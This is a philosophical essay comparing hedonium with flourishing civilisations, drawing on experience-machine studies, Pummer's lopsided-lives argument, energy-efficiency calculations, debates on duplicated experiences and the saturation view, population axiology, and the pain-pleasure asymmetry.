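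A flourishing civilisation is also a fragile goal. Its supporters have to get every factor of flourishing right, including any that nobody has yet listed, whereas a hedonist has to get only pleasure right.

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom asks what people would do in a "solved world" where machines do everything better, a question that Fun Theory leaves open. Leisure is affected as well as work. Exercise loses its practical purpose if a pill keeps everyone fit, and so does study if people can add knowledge directly to their brains. Bostrom's defence of such a life has five parts. It would contain enormous pleasure, which is the only one of the five that hedonium would supply. Its experiences could also be rich, as when people appreciate beauty. People could still do things for their own sake. They could give themselves artificial purposes, as golfers do when they accept rules against carrying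 the ball to the hole. They would also belong to a culture and have ties to other people, some of which create tasks that a machine can't take over, such as keeping a promise to do something yourself.

### The experience machine

The best-known argument that pleasure is not enough comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick imagines neuropsychologists who offer to float you in a tank and stimulate your brain so that you feel you are writing a great novel or making a friend. In his 1989 version, which Lorenzo Buscicchi quotes in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, you enter for life and forget having entered. Everyone else may enter too, so you need not stay outside to help them.

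The argument runs as follows:

1. If hedonism is true, a life with more pleasure is better for the person living it, whatever causes the pleasure.
2. Life in the machine contains more pleasure than life outside.
3. So if hedonism is true, life in the machine is better for you.
4. Most people who consider the offer would refuse it.
5. The best explanation of their refusal is that something besides pleasure, such as contact with reality, is good for people in itself.
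6. So hedonism is probably false.

Buscicchi emphasises that the fifth step is an inference to the best explanation. The fact that most reasonable people value reality doesn't by itself prove that reality is valuable, although some philosophers argue that it does. Most people value wealth, and nobody makes a mistake by not valuing it. Buscicchi's inference can still be challenged with a better explanation of the refusals, which several researchers have looked for since 2010.

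### Testing the refusal

Felipe De Brigard (2010) reversed the story by asking students to imagine that they had spent their whole lives in an experience machine and could now unplug. Each version of the question went to 24 students. When their real life was in a maximum-security prison, only 3 chose it. When it was the life of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, half preferred to stay in the machine. People who greatly valued contact with reality should have been keener to leave. De Brigard concluded that people prefer whatever life they already have, a tendency called status quo bias. He defends the same explanation in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025).

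The reversal is flawed because it makes the machine the status quo, so any status quo bias favours staying in it. De Brigard also never gave Nozick's original story to comparable students. Weijers (2013) did so in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, and 66 of 79 first-year philosophy and marketing students refused to plug in. About a third of those who refused gave reasons that the story rules out, such as fear that the machine would malfunction.

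Weijers then changed the story in stages. Removing distractions such as these raised acceptance by 16 percentage points. Asking what a stranger called Boris should do, instead of what the students themselves should do, added another 12. Finally, saying that Boris had already spent half his life in a machine, so that neither option was the status quo, added 12 more. In that final version, 54.5% of 77 students said Boris should choose the machine. Weijers concluded that the improved story gives no strong evidence for or against hedonism.

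In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) pointed out that Boris had far more fun in the machine than outside it. Someone might believe that reality is good for people and still think that so much extra pleasure outweighs it. Rowland therefore rewrote the story so that both lives were equally happy and gave it to 81 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay. Seventy-three chose the real life. Of the other eight, seven had apparently ticked the wrong box or believed that the machine was safer or more pleasant.

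Buscicchi objects that Rowland didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good. Even a fairly convinced hedonist should choose reality here, because doing so means giving up no pleasure and reality might turn out to matter. Rowland partly anticipated this by asking people to explain their answers. Most of the 73 wrote that reality matters in itself, and only one said it made no difference which life Boris chose. This is good evidence that people give reality some weight, but it doesn't show how much pleasure they would give up for it, which is the trade-off hedonium presents.

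Later experiments suggest that many people care little about contact with reality, provided that they keep their relationships. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) asked 140 Americans what would be best for themselves, and 42% said they should accept a permanent place in a machine that offered vastly more enjoyable experiences and no health problems. Weijers told another 101 people that their family and friends had all entered machines of their own and could no longer be contacted, and 68% of this group accepted. Much of what people want from reality therefore seems to be the company of particular people. A digital civilisation could provide that, since its citizens would meet real minds even in simulated surroundings.

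Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, found that acceptance was 29% for the machine and 53% for a pill. But the pill is a different offer because it changes how people feel without changing what they perceive. Someone who takes it can still have a real job and marriage.

Professional philosophers are less willing to enter the experience machine than most of these groups. In the 2020 survey, 77% of the 1,642 who answered would not enter or leaned against it, and 13% would enter or leaned towards it. On wellbeing, 53% favoured an objective list, 19% desire satisfaction, and 13% "hedonism/experientialism". That last option is wider than hedonism, because an experientialist may value variety in experiences as well as pleasure. Bourget and Chalmers, in *Editors' thoughts*, concede that perhaps they should have asked whether entering is rational instead of whether the respondent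 would enter, since people can refuse for their children's sake.

Training doesn't seem to prevent philosophers from misreading the story either. Buscicchi reports a 2018 study by Guido Löhr in which 46% of the philosophers who chose reality had ignored or embellished part of it, compared with 39% of other people. The philosophers were also only slightly more consistent across versions of the story.

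Inglis (2021) tested a scenario much closer to hedonium than those in the other experiments, asking people at a Chinese university to imagine every sentient being connected to a machine that gives a constant heroin-like high, with no simulated world. Only 5.3% considered this a good future that we should want. Buscicchi suggests that respondents may have imagined boredom or disgust, or given a moral judgement instead of one about wellbeing. The second possibility matters less for galaxies, because what to build there is a moral question anyway. A better reason for caution is that Inglis's scenario connects everyone who already exists to the machine. Some people who reject that may not object to creating new blissful minds in empty space.

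### How hedonists explain the refusal

Hedonists have several explanations of their own for why people refuse the machine. Matthew Silverstein argued in 2000 that pleasure shapes all our desires, including the desire for truth, so even people who refuse are ultimately moved by pleasure. As Buscicchi observes, this requires a strong theory of motivation, and the refusals are evidence against that theory. A weaker and more believable version is that people refuse because the thought of climbing into the tank is distressing. People often avoid a brief unpleasantness even when they lose a larger benefit by doing so, as when they put off going to the dentist.

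Other hedonists appeal to morality. Only a real life can help other people, and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer think this affects our judgement of which life is better for the person living it. Some of the philosophers in Löhr's study gave answers of this kind, such as that a girlfriend would be sad. A hedonistic utilitarian might also refuse the machine because someone who stays outside could persuade two others to enter.

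Ben Bramble raised the possibility that the experience machine wouldn't preserve the person who enters it. To make an unremarkable person believe they had written a masterpiece, the machine would have to erase their memory of entering, and perhaps much more. People who refuse to enter might then simply be trying to preserve themselves.

These explanations all concern somebody who has a life to leave, so they don't apply to a newly created mind in a distant galaxy, which abandons nobody and loses no earlier self. People who still think its life would be missing something need another reason. Roger Crisp's version of the thought experiment, in which nobody chooses whether to enter the machine, suggests one. He compares two lives that feel the same, one full of real discoveries and friendships and the other spent in a machine. Most people think the real life is better, which hedonists have to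 deny.

Hedonium is also easier to defend than the experience machine in one respect, because it may involve no deception. A person in the machine has false beliefs about nearly everything, while a mind that feels only bliss might have no beliefs at all. But such a mind would also lack the experiences of friendship and discovery that the machine provides. Anyone who values such experiences, even simulated ones, could accept the machine and still reject hedonium.

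### Lopsided lives

Pluralists think that several kinds of thing are good for people in themselves, so they have to explain how those goods combine. In *Lopsided Lives*, Pummer (2017) argues that this is harder than it looks. His main examples are lives with vast amounts of knowledge, friendship and freedom but no pleasure and a great deal of pain. There is plausibly a limit to how good such a life can be, however much knowledge and friendship we add.

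Suppose a pluralist accepts a limit on how good a pleasureless life can be if it contains at least a certain amount of pain, but no limit if it contains less. Take two lives that are identical except that one contains exactly that amount of pain and the other slightly less. Then add the same enormous quantity of knowledge and friendship to both. The life with slightly less pain can become as good as we like, while the other stays below its limit. A tiny difference in pain has made an unlimited difference to how good the lives can be. Pummer calls this "hypersensitivity" and finds it very hard to believe. Requiring some minimum of pleasure as well only moves the threshold. Calling the threshold vague may not help either, because two leading theories of vagueness still imply that there is a threshold somewhere.

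A pluralist could instead cap what the other goods contribute to any life. Pummer illustrates this with four painless lives and a cap of 1,000:

| Life | Units of pleasure | Units of other goods | What the other goods contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 100 | 5 | 300 |
| P | 100 | 200 | 999 |
| W | 100 | 500 | 999.99 |
| V | 100 | 20,000,000 | 999.999 |

Going from 5 units to 200 adds 699 points to the value of a life, but going from 500 to 20 million adds less than a hundredth of a point. Pummer thinks it implausible that the smaller increase could matter so much and the much larger one hardly at all.

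Hedonism avoids both problems because it counts only one kind of good. Pummer presents the puzzle as a new argument for hedonism, but acknowledges that similar puzzles may favour other theories. There also seems to be a limit to how good a life can be if it contains no satisfied desires and much frustration, however pleasant it is. If that intuition leads to the same difficulties, it supports the theory that only satisfied desires matter. Pummer's argument therefore gives some reason to prefer a theory with a single good, but much less reason to think that this good is pleasure.

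Hedonium is lopsided in the opposite direction, with immense pleasure and nothing else, and a pluralist who wants to rank it low faces the same choices. Multiplying the goods together makes hedonium worthless, because it contains none of the others. But a trillion units of pleasure multiplied by a millionth of a unit of knowledge comes to a million, so a tiny amount of knowledge would make a worthless mind extremely valuable, which is hypersensitivity again. The amounts of pleasure in a human life are too small for this problem to be noticeable, but the amounts in a galaxy would be large enough.

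Capping the value that pleasure can add to any one mind doesn't help, because whoever builds hedonium also chooses how many minds to make. If the cap is 1,000 points, the builder can make a trillion minds with 500 points each, and on the total view their combined value still has no limit. The cap also makes the value of a lump of hedonium depend heavily on whether it is one mind or a trillion, although the pleasure in it might be the same either way.

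### What flourishing costs

How these views rank the two galaxies depends on energy. Suppose that hedonium produces one unit of pleasure from one unit of energy, and that a flourishing life needs *k* units of energy for the same pleasure, because perception, memory and conversation all use some. Let *g* be the value of everything else that is good in the flourishing life, measured in the same units. If the goods simply add up, flourishing produces

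(1 + *g*) ÷ *k*

units of value per unit of energy, while hedonium produces 1. Flourishing is the better use of energy only if *k* is less than 1 + *g*.

Take a pluralist who thinks that the friendship, knowledge and achievement in a good life are worth four times its pleasure. They should prefer the flourishing civilisation as long as it costs less than five times as much energy. At ten times the energy it produces half as much value as hedonium would. The limit is always one divided by pleasure's share of the life's value:

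| Pleasure's share of a good life's value | Largest *k* before hedonium is better |
|---|---|
| 100% (hedonism) | 1 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 20% | 5 |
| 1% | 100 |
| 0.2% | 500 |

A realistic *k* could be far above 5. If a person uses ten kilowatts and an equally happy 20-watt brain could serve as hedonium, *k* is 500. Removing the parts of that brain that pleasure doesn't require would raise *k* further. Digital citizens would lower *k*, perhaps by a great deal, but their minds would still need to do more than feel pleasure.

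Few pluralists can think that pleasure makes up only 0.2% of a good life's value. Someone who would give up real friendship and achievement for a simulated life with twice the pleasure must value those goods no more than the pleasure they have now. Unless the simulation preserves some of the other goods, that person's limit is *k* = 2. Many people who accepted Weijers's machine may be in this position. If they simply add goods together, they should probably want hedonium.

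For a pure hedonist, *g* is zero, so a flourishing civilisation wastes 80% of its energy when *k* is 5 and 99.8% when *k* is 500.

These numbers change the comparison between Moorhouse and MacAskill's blissful "happiness machines" and a civilisation rich in other goods. With *k* at 500, and the other goods worth four times the pleasure for the pluralist who adds, three evaluators would score the two galaxies like this:

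| How the evaluator counts | Galaxy of happiness machines | Galaxy of flourishing societies |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure only | 100% | 0.2% |
| Pleasure plus other goods | 100% | 1% |
| Pleasure multiplied by other goods | 0% | 100% |

The hedonist and the pluralist who multiplies the values of different goods each see the other's ideal as a nearly total loss. The pluralist who adds those values agrees with the hedonist about what to build, despite valuing everything on the objective list. Believing in many goods is therefore not enough to justify giving up so much pleasure for a flourishing civilisation. Its supporters must also believe that pleasure is worth little without the other goods, which exposes them to Pummer's objection.

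Multiplying doesn't lead back to common-sense utopia, however. Suppose that a galaxy's value is the square root of its pleasure times its other goods, and that a builder can produce each separately, with a constant amount of energy per unit. The best plan is then to use half the energy for each, however much a unit of either requires. That galaxy would contain half of the pleasure a hedonist could produce with it, instead of a five-hundredth. Its inhabitants would have friends and knowledge and would be far happier than anyone in common-sense utopia. But this works only if a designer can increase the delight people take in a friendship without making the friendship shallower, and nobody yet knows whether a mind in that much bliss would still care how its friends were doing.

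## A billion copies of one good experience

Ranking hedonium against flourishing societies by value per unit of energy assumes that twice as much of either is twice as good. In 2025, David Manheim objected to Dickens that a billion runs of one wonderful experience are not a billion times better than a single run. Dickens disagreed and added that the beings need not be copies.

Manheim granted that a universe without copies would be very different, but expected coordination between galaxies to be an unsolvable problem. If he meant that distant builders might duplicate one another's work, a single civilisation can easily prevent this by assigning each galaxy its own range of experiences before anyone sets out.

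Manheim's doubt about copies could rest on the claim that running the same program again produces no further experience, or on the claim that it produces a further experience that is worth less.

### Whether a copy has its own experience

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asked whether two brains in exactly the same conscious state support two experiences or a single shared one. He called the first view "Duplication" and the second "Unification", and defended Duplication mostly by examining what Unification would imply.

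If Unification is true, copying a brain in severe pain adds no pain, so a hedonist has no reason to object. Torturing someone would also add no pain if an exact copy of the victim's brain state already existed somewhere. The universe may well be infinite. If it is, random processes would almost certainly produce every possible human brain state somewhere, so under Unification nobody could cause any pain or pleasure.

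In a 2008 mailing-list discussion, Bruno called this reasoning wishful thinking, and an unwelcome conclusion can indeed be true. But Bostrom also had an argument about evidence, which is harder to dismiss. Astronomers measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation as 2.7 kelvin. In an infinite universe, some observers with faulty readings will see 3.1 kelvin. We trust our reading because far more observers see the true value than a false one. If identical experiences count only once, the two readings are equally common, and we can't use ours as evidence of the true temperature. Accepting both Unification and an infinite universe therefore undermines the astronomy that suggested the universe was infinite.

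Bostrom could find only one explicit defence of Unification, by the philosopher Arnold Zuboff. Zuboff imagined two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, receiving identical inputs, while a surgeon swaps their parts piece by piece. If you are one of the brains, you never seem to cross the table, yet you end up on the other side, so Zuboff concluded that you were on both sides all along. Bostrom replied that there are two lumps of brain matter at every moment, each with its own experience, whatever we say about which person is where.

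Duplication leads to a strange result in a case Bostrom imagined, where a computer made of copper wire runs a conscious mind. Someone slides a thin insulating sheet lengthwise through every component and then pulls the halves apart, leaving two computers that run the same mind. Bostrom thought the experience doubles when the insulation goes in, because until then current could cross between the halves if something blocked its path, so they could not compute independently.

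Manheim objected that counting copies gives moral weight to the thickness of wires or the distance between computers. Bostrom's account avoids both problems, because distance makes no difference and a thick wire counts once unless someone insulates its halves from each other. But if no current would have crossed between the halves anyway, insulating them doubles the pleasure without changing any signal. A hedonium builder could therefore get twice the pleasure from the same current by splitting every wire in two, and could keep splitting until the wires became unreliable. Even then, the pleasure might fall only gradually, because Bostrom accepted that unreliable parts could produce a fraction of an experience, such as 0.85, that feels just like a whole one.

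Unification is hard to reconcile with the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. One commenter on Dickens's essay had been confident that copies add nothing, but became much less sure after noticing this tension. Suppose one quantum device has a one-in-a-million chance of hurting somebody and another has a 99% chance. With either device, the painful experience occurs in some branch and the painless one in another. Anyone who considers only whether an experience exists, and not how much of it exists, has no reason to prefer the safer device. Manheim replied that people in separate branches either are a single being or differ because their lives will diverge. That may settle how many people there are, but it doesn't explain why anyone should prefer the safer device.

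The case for Duplication is stronger. It has the odd implication that a strip of insulation can double an experience, but Unification casts doubt on whether we can affect anyone's experience at all.

### Near-copies and the value of variety

Someone who dislikes a galaxy full of copies probably dislikes one full of near-copies too. In Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), MacAskill presents a theory, developed with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, on which each further near-copy adds less value than the one before. The theory arranges possible experiences in a landscape, with similar ones close together. Each experience that exists lights up its spot and a small area around it. More welfare at a spot makes it brighter, up to a limit, and the value of a world is the light from good experiences minus the light from bad ones.

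A toy version gives the brightness of a spot as *x*/(*x* + 1), where *x* is the welfare there. One experience with a welfare of 1 then produces 0.5 units of value, and a billion copies produce just under 1, which is less than twice as much. MacAskill expects saturation to begin much later. If we replace the 1 in the formula with a trillion, a billion copies are worth 999 million times as much as one. But the 5 × 10<sup>35</sup> copies that a galaxy could run on 20 watts each are worth only about a trillion times as much as one. Someone could therefore agree with Dickens about a billion copies and still think that a galaxy of them would be almost entirely wasted.

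Dickens's reply to Manheim is stronger against Unification than against the Saturation View. Just 133 independent yes-or-no features can distinguish 10<sup>40</sup> experiences, and they could be as trivial as the colour of a wall. MacAskill pointed out in reply to critics of *The Saturation View* that, under Unification, repeating an experience with one background colour changed gives it full value again. The best future might then consist of vast numbers of almost identical lives. A saturationist wants experiences that differ in ways that matter, and even a wide variety of human-like lives might cover only a small part of the landscape of possible experiences.

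MacAskill's main argument for variety begins with the claim that most people, if offered an extremely long life, would choose many different wonderful experiences over endless repetition of the best one, even if they were guaranteed never to be bored. He thinks the same should hold across lives, because utilitarians often deny that the boundaries between people matter morally.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that if everyone in a universe already lives the best possible life, replacing some of those lives with different, slightly worse ones adds variety but leaves nobody better off. A commenter on Forethought's newsletter similarly complained that a person's wellbeing would matter for its contribution to a diverse collection and not for that person's own sake. MacAskill answered that someone who chooses a varied life also makes some moments worse than they could have been, and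 that nobody can legitimately complain on those moments' behalf. This reply will persuade people who already think of everyone as parts of one great life. For anyone else, the two cases differ, because a person enjoys the variety in their own life, but nobody lives through all the galaxies to enjoy theirs.

A reader of MacAskill's replies suggested that an objective-list theorist could explain much of the dislike of copies without valuing variety in the universe. If good relationships require people who differ from one another, the smallest thing worth copying is a community. The reader did not find a universe of copied, improved Earths obviously worse than a more varied one. On this view, flourishing civilisations could be mass-produced, just as hedonium could.

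### Why value might grow in proportion

The formal case for counting every copy equally rests on separability, the idea that the value a galaxy of blissful minds adds doesn't depend on what exists elsewhere. If this is right, each identical galaxy adds the same amount of value, so a thousand are worth a thousand times as much as one. Without separability, the welfare of the ancient Egyptians could affect which future we should create, which seems absurd.

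The economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson proved which separable theories are left once some standard technical axioms are added. As Forethought reports the result, they are the critical-level views, which give a population the value

(*w*<sub>1</sub> − *c*) + (*w*<sub>2</sub> − *c*) + … + (*w*<sub>*n*</sub> − *c*),

where each *w* is one person's lifetime wellbeing and *c* is a fixed critical level. The total view is the special case in which *c* is zero. For lives of any given quality, the value is strictly proportional to the number of lives.

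MacAskill gives a version of the Egyptian case that supports rejecting separability. If perfect replicas of an Egyptian society had already existed trillions of times, it would seem natural to prefer creating something new.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also use the other argument for linear value, that a curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch. Our stretch is short if we can affect only a tiny part of the universe. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, estimate that the whole universe is at least 154 times the size of the part we could reach. Suppose it is exactly 154 times the size, and that others are already making good use of everything beyond our reach. Let *x* be the total amount of good, measured so that perfect use of our 20 billion galaxies adds 1. The table shows how much of that gain we would get by using only half of our galaxies. If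 value were strictly proportional to *x*, we would get 50%.

| Value of the universe | Nothing of value elsewhere | The rest of the universe well used |
|---|---|---|
| √*x* | 70.7% | 50.04% |
| *x*/(*x* + 1) | 66.7% | 50.2% |
| 1 − *e*<sup>−10*x*</sup> | 99.3% | 99.3% |

The first two curves become almost straight, as Moorhouse and MacAskill predict, even though the value of *x*/(*x* + 1) can never exceed 1. The last curve doesn't straighten. On that curve, goods elsewhere reduce the value of the first and second halves of our galaxies by the same factor, so the first half still supplies nearly all of the gain. A curve is nearly straight over the range we can affect when our contribution is small compared with the distance over which the curve bends. Being a small part of a large universe doesn't guarantee that, so the argument covers many curved views but not all.

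Tarsney and Thomas prove related results for several well-known theories. Average utilitarianism ranks populations by their average wellbeing, but it can still favour creating many new people over helping existing ones if enough others exist regardless. Suppose ten billion people have a wellbeing of 1, and we can either raise them all to 2 or create 10<sup>17</sup> new people with a wellbeing of 1.5. If nobody else exists, raising the ten billion to 2 gives the higher average. But if 10<sup>20</sup> other people or animals exist whatever we do, with an average wellbeing of zero, raising the ten billion to 2 increases the overall average by only 10<sup>−10</sup>. Creating the new people increases it by about 0.0015, which is 15 million times as much.

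In general, when the unaffected population is large enough, average utilitarianism gives the same verdicts as a critical-level view whose critical level is that population's average wellbeing. Tarsney and Thomas worked out what this implies for catastrophes that would prevent a future population of 10<sup>17</sup> from existing. They gave the present ten billion people a wellbeing of 1, the future people 2 and the unaffected population an average of 0, and started from a 50% risk. On their figures, the present generation should give up the following share of its wellbeing to reduce the risk by one in a billion:

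| Size of the unaffected population | Sacrifice worth making |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0000002% |
| 10<sup>13</sup> | 0.0004% |
| 10<sup>20</sup> | 2% |

Earth's past supplies a large part of such a population. Tarsney and Thomas estimate conservatively that 6.6 × 10<sup>17</sup> mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out, and 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> vertebrates in the past 500 million years. These animals outnumber any future population confined to Earth, but not one that spreads through space, for which the paper cites Bostrom's estimate of 10<sup>52</sup> lives. Average utilitarianism becomes linear about whole galaxies only if there are vast alien populations outside our reach, and Tarsney and Thomas call the existence of such populations "entirely speculative".

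For an average utilitarian, aliens would also change which projects are worth doing. If aliens have filled their own galaxies with bliss, average welfare is very high, and adding ordinary flourishing lives here would make the universe worse by lowering it. If the beings our choices don't affect are mostly wild animals with short, hard lives, the average is low, and almost any happy life would raise it.

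A defender of average utilitarianism could avoid all this by counting only those in our causal future, whom our choices might still affect. Tarsney and Thomas reply that this gives up the appealing idea of making the world as a whole better. It can also set people with the same values against each other. Suppose Ann must create either one person with a wellbeing of 0, who will die before Bob makes his choice, or one with −1, who will live after it. Bob will then create either three people with a wellbeing of 5 or one with 6. If Ann creates the person at 0, Bob no longer counts that life, so he creates the one person at 6, and Ann's average is 3. If she creates the person at −1, Bob creates the three people at 5, because they offset the bad life more than one person at 6 would, and the average is 3.5 for both. Ann therefore creates the person at −1, though both would have preferred the person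 at 0 followed by the three at 5, which gives Ann an average of 3.75 and Bob 5.

Manheim was unconvinced by their treatment of this restriction and thought the paper called for a much longer response. The example does show that the restriction has a drawback, but someone who finds it absurd to consider the wellbeing of dinosaurs may accept it.

### Bounds, critical levels and neutrality

A person can also hold that there is an upper limit on the value of the difference humanity makes, rather than on the value of the universe as a whole. One excellent solar system might then achieve most of what matters, and filling galaxies would add little. Moorhouse and MacAskill think such views have a serious flaw, because the views can favour one option over another that is at least as likely to reach every level of overall goodness and more likely to reach some.

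These views may also be harder to satisfy than they look, depending on how they combine good and bad. Suppose someone limits the total value of good things and the total disvalue of bad things separately, then subtracts the second from the first, and that one star's worth of common-sense utopia already achieves half of the possible good. If they treat bad things symmetrically, one star's worth of misery cancels half of the possible good. A civilisation that fills every reachable galaxy almost perfectly, but lets this much misery persist, achieves at most half the maximum. MacAskill and finm (2025), in *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, put the tolerable share of resources devoted to bad ends at less than one part in 10<sup>22</sup>. Someone with this view would care little about making more hedonium and far more about preventing any dolorium from existing.

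Alternatively, a view could subtract the bad from the good first and apply the limit to the result. Such a view is much easier to satisfy, but it has an odd consequence. If a million galaxies of bliss and a million of equally weighty misery cancel out, adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would make the future mostly great. A commenter proposed avoiding this by multiplying average wellbeing by a function of population size that levels off, since one more happy star would barely change the average. MacAskill agreed that this solves the problem, but noted that the proposal must still concern only the difference humanity makes, or it becomes roughly linear in practice.

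People sometimes adopt a critical level above zero to avoid preferring enormous populations of barely good lives. Scale matters as much as ever on this view, but adding minds can make the outcome worse. If the critical level is 10, a trillion units of pleasure spread over a trillion brief minds with 1 unit each is worth minus 9 trillion. The same pleasure concentrated in ten billion longer-lived minds with 100 units each is worth plus 900 billion. On the total view, both populations are worth a trillion. Trammell's planets of mediocre experience and hedonium made of very short-lived minds could therefore both be disasters on a critical-level view.

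Other people think that we should make existing people happy but have no reason to create happy people, a view best known in the philosopher Jan Narveson's formulation. On this view, we have no reason to fill an empty galaxy with either hedonium or flourishing societies. But it is hard to say what "no reason" means. Suppose it means that creating someone is exactly as good as not creating them. Then creating Clara with a wellbeing of 5 and creating her with a wellbeing of 10 are both exactly as good as not creating her, so they must be equally good, although the second is plainly better for Clara. A defender can say instead that existence and non-existence are not precisely comparable. That avoids the contradiction but makes it hard to weigh a new galaxy of happy people against even a small loss to those already alive.

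### Adding to an infinite universe

If the universe contains infinitely many happy beings, its total wellbeing is already infinite. The total stays infinite whether we fill another galaxy with bliss or destroy one, so under the total view in its simplest form, neither act is better than the other.

When a choice has only finite effects, the natural way to compare the infinite worlds it could lead to is to look at where they differ. Two worlds that are identical except in our 20 billion galaxies differ by a finite amount. Tarsney and Thomas suggest extending their results to infinite populations in this way. Choices that affect infinitely many places are harder to compare. One proposal is to add up wellbeing inside an ever-larger region and see how the total changes as the region grows. But moving infinitely many happy planets an inch closer together raises the total inside every such region,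 so under this proposal the move could outweigh any finite number of new dystopias.

A theory that values variety cannot use the finite repair so easily, because what we add is worth less if similar things exist elsewhere. The reader who proposed copying improved Earths also pointed out that an infinite and sufficiently varied universe would contain every possible experience infinitely often. Every spot in MacAskill's landscape would then already be at its limit, so nothing we built could add value.

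MacAskill acknowledges in his draft that we may live in such a universe. One response is to accept that our additions would then be worth nothing. He leans towards measuring welfare with hyperreal numbers, which include infinitely small quantities, so that one more copy still makes the world better by an infinitesimal amount. But any difference larger than an infinitesimal outweighs every infinitesimal one, so a saturationist who gives even a small probability to a universe with dark spots left should decide what to build as though dark spots remain.

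## Leaving most of the universe empty

The owner of a galaxy could also leave it empty. People have several reasons for preferring this, including that an empty galaxy contains no suffering, which nobody can guarantee of a full one.

Some people think that pain counts for far more than pleasure, so a little suffering could outweigh a galaxy of bliss. Others think that missing pleasure is no loss if nobody exists to miss it. Conservationists think that untouched places are valuable in themselves. These reasons have different implications for particular cases:

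| Reason for leaving galaxies empty | A chance to make hedonium with no risk of pain | A distant planet of suffering wild animals |
|---|---|---|
| Pain counts for far more than pleasure | Take it | Intervene |
| Missing pleasure harms nobody | No reason to take it | Intervene |
| Untouched places have value | Refuse it | Leave it alone |

People who merely give pain more weight therefore object to hedonium only if enough suffering would come with it.

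### The energy cost of pain and pleasure

Shulman's formula in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* values a settled galaxy, for a hedonistic utilitarian, at

(energy spent on hedonium × *H*) − (energy spent on dolorium × *D*),

where *H* is hedonium's yield of pleasure per joule and *D* is dolorium's yield of pain. If *H* equals *D*, the galaxy is good as long as it contains more hedonium than dolorium. Shulman thought that even quite weak benevolence might be enough to ensure this.

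He expected *H* and *D* to be equal by default. The worst human pains may well be more intense than the best human pleasures, but he attributed this to evolution. A fatal injury deprives an animal of all its future offspring, while a single sex act adds far fewer, so natural selection would have favored making the injury feel more intense. Hedonium doesn't have to guide an animal's behavior, so its designer can set pleasure to its maximum. If a feeling also needs links to memory and decision-making, pleasure and pain should need them equally.

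The writer Gwern objected in the comments that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, so good mental states might be rarer than bad ones. Gwern added that stimulating nerves easily causes horrific pain, while pleasure seems hard to induce. Shulman replied that evolution explains these facts too. He argued that evolution wired pain to the nerves more directly than pleasure because injury happens at a definite place where a nerve can detect it, while good fortune is harder to identify.

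Gwern answered that the argument was about entropy, or disorder, not evolution. If pleasure is a more orderly state than pain, it takes more work to create and maintain in any kind of mind. Shulman agreed that a healthy body is more orderly than a damaged one. But pain accompanies damage because it evolved as a signal of damage, and he saw no need for artificial minds to work the same way.

Shulman's answer is convincing about energy use. A working computer is an extremely rare arrangement of matter, but its rarity doesn't determine how much electricity it uses. Rarity matters more when somebody is searching for a design, or when a machine breaks. If most faults in a blissful mind made it suffer instead of switching it off, hedonium would produce some pain by accident.

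A later comment pointed out that some minds care about the outside world and have accurate information about it. To satisfy them, someone has to arrange the world as they want it, which takes a great deal of order. Hedonium can avoid this because it need not know anything about the world, but a flourishing civilisation can't, since its members' happiness depends partly on their friendships and projects really going well.

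The philosopher Simon Knutsson (2017) doubted that the comparison had a clear meaning. He asked readers to imagine comparing the energy efficiency of fear and pride by counting "fearons" and "pridons" per joule. Nobody could say which was more efficient without knowing what one fearon was. A common proposal for pleasure and pain is to count just noticeable differences, the smallest changes a person can detect. But a machine that produced as many of these differences as possible might not strike us as suffering very badly. So whether *H* equals *D* may depend on how we define a unit, and the definition that makes them equal may not be the one that matters morally.

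Shulman had suggested using agents' choices or the number of neuron-equivalents involved as evidence. Knutsson wanted him to explain how such data could support *H* = *D*. To compare the neurons needed for equal amounts of pleasure and pain, one must already know which amounts are equal.

Knutsson also stressed that *H* and *D* are rates, not intensities. The most efficient way to produce pain might be to run a vast number of mildly uncomfortable minds. *H* could therefore equal *D* even if the worst possible pain were far more intense than the best possible pleasure. Anyone who thinks that extreme suffering matters in a special way needs to know about intensity, which the formula leaves out.

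Finally, the formula omits the resources needed to make the hardware and its software, and pain might require fewer. This omission matters less the longer the hardware runs. Suppose hedonium hardware takes 10 joules to make, dolorium hardware takes 1, and each then uses 1,000 joules before it wears out. Counting construction, hedonium's output per joule would be less than 1% below dolorium's. The difference would matter much more to somebody who wanted to make dolorium quickly and with few resources, as a person carrying out a threat might.

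### Whether pleasure is the opposite of pain

Shulman's subtraction requires a scale on which pleasure can cancel pain. Moen's dimensionalism would provide one, because it treats pleasure and pain as opposite sides of a single dimension. Magnus Vinding, who writes for the research organisation Center for Reducing Suffering, thinks no such dimension exists.

In *A phenomenological argument against a positive counterpart to suffering*, Vinding (2022) accepts that people can feel intense excitement, gratitude, awe and love, but he finds no property in these feelings that makes them the reverse of suffering. He compares the idea to "anti-noise". Nothing is quieter than silence, and in his view no experience is further from suffering than one that contains none. He suggests that people believe otherwise partly because they habitually think in positive and negative numbers. Pleasant feelings also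 often relieve overlooked discomforts, so we may mistake relief for something better than the absence of discomfort.

Older traditions contain similar ideas. *Minimalist views of wellbeing*, an essay on the EA Forum, describes a Buddhist account on which wellbeing is the end of suffering and dissatisfaction, and other things are good for us only if they contribute to that. It also describes tranquilism, on which the value of an experience depends only on how much we want it to change. If any of these views is right, a perfectly untroubled mind is already as well off as a mind can be. *H* is then effectively zero, and a galaxy of perfect hedonium is no better than an empty one.

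Vinding also cites research suggesting that pleasure and pain are two different types of experience, though he gives it less weight than introspection. The research is weak evidence here, since most people regard warmth and cold as opposites even though separate receptors in the skin detect them. Introspection is also hard to use as evidence, because many people who examine their own joy would say it feels good in itself. Vinding can reply that they missed some faint discomfort that the joy removed, but if no report could count against that reply, the reply gives his view little support.

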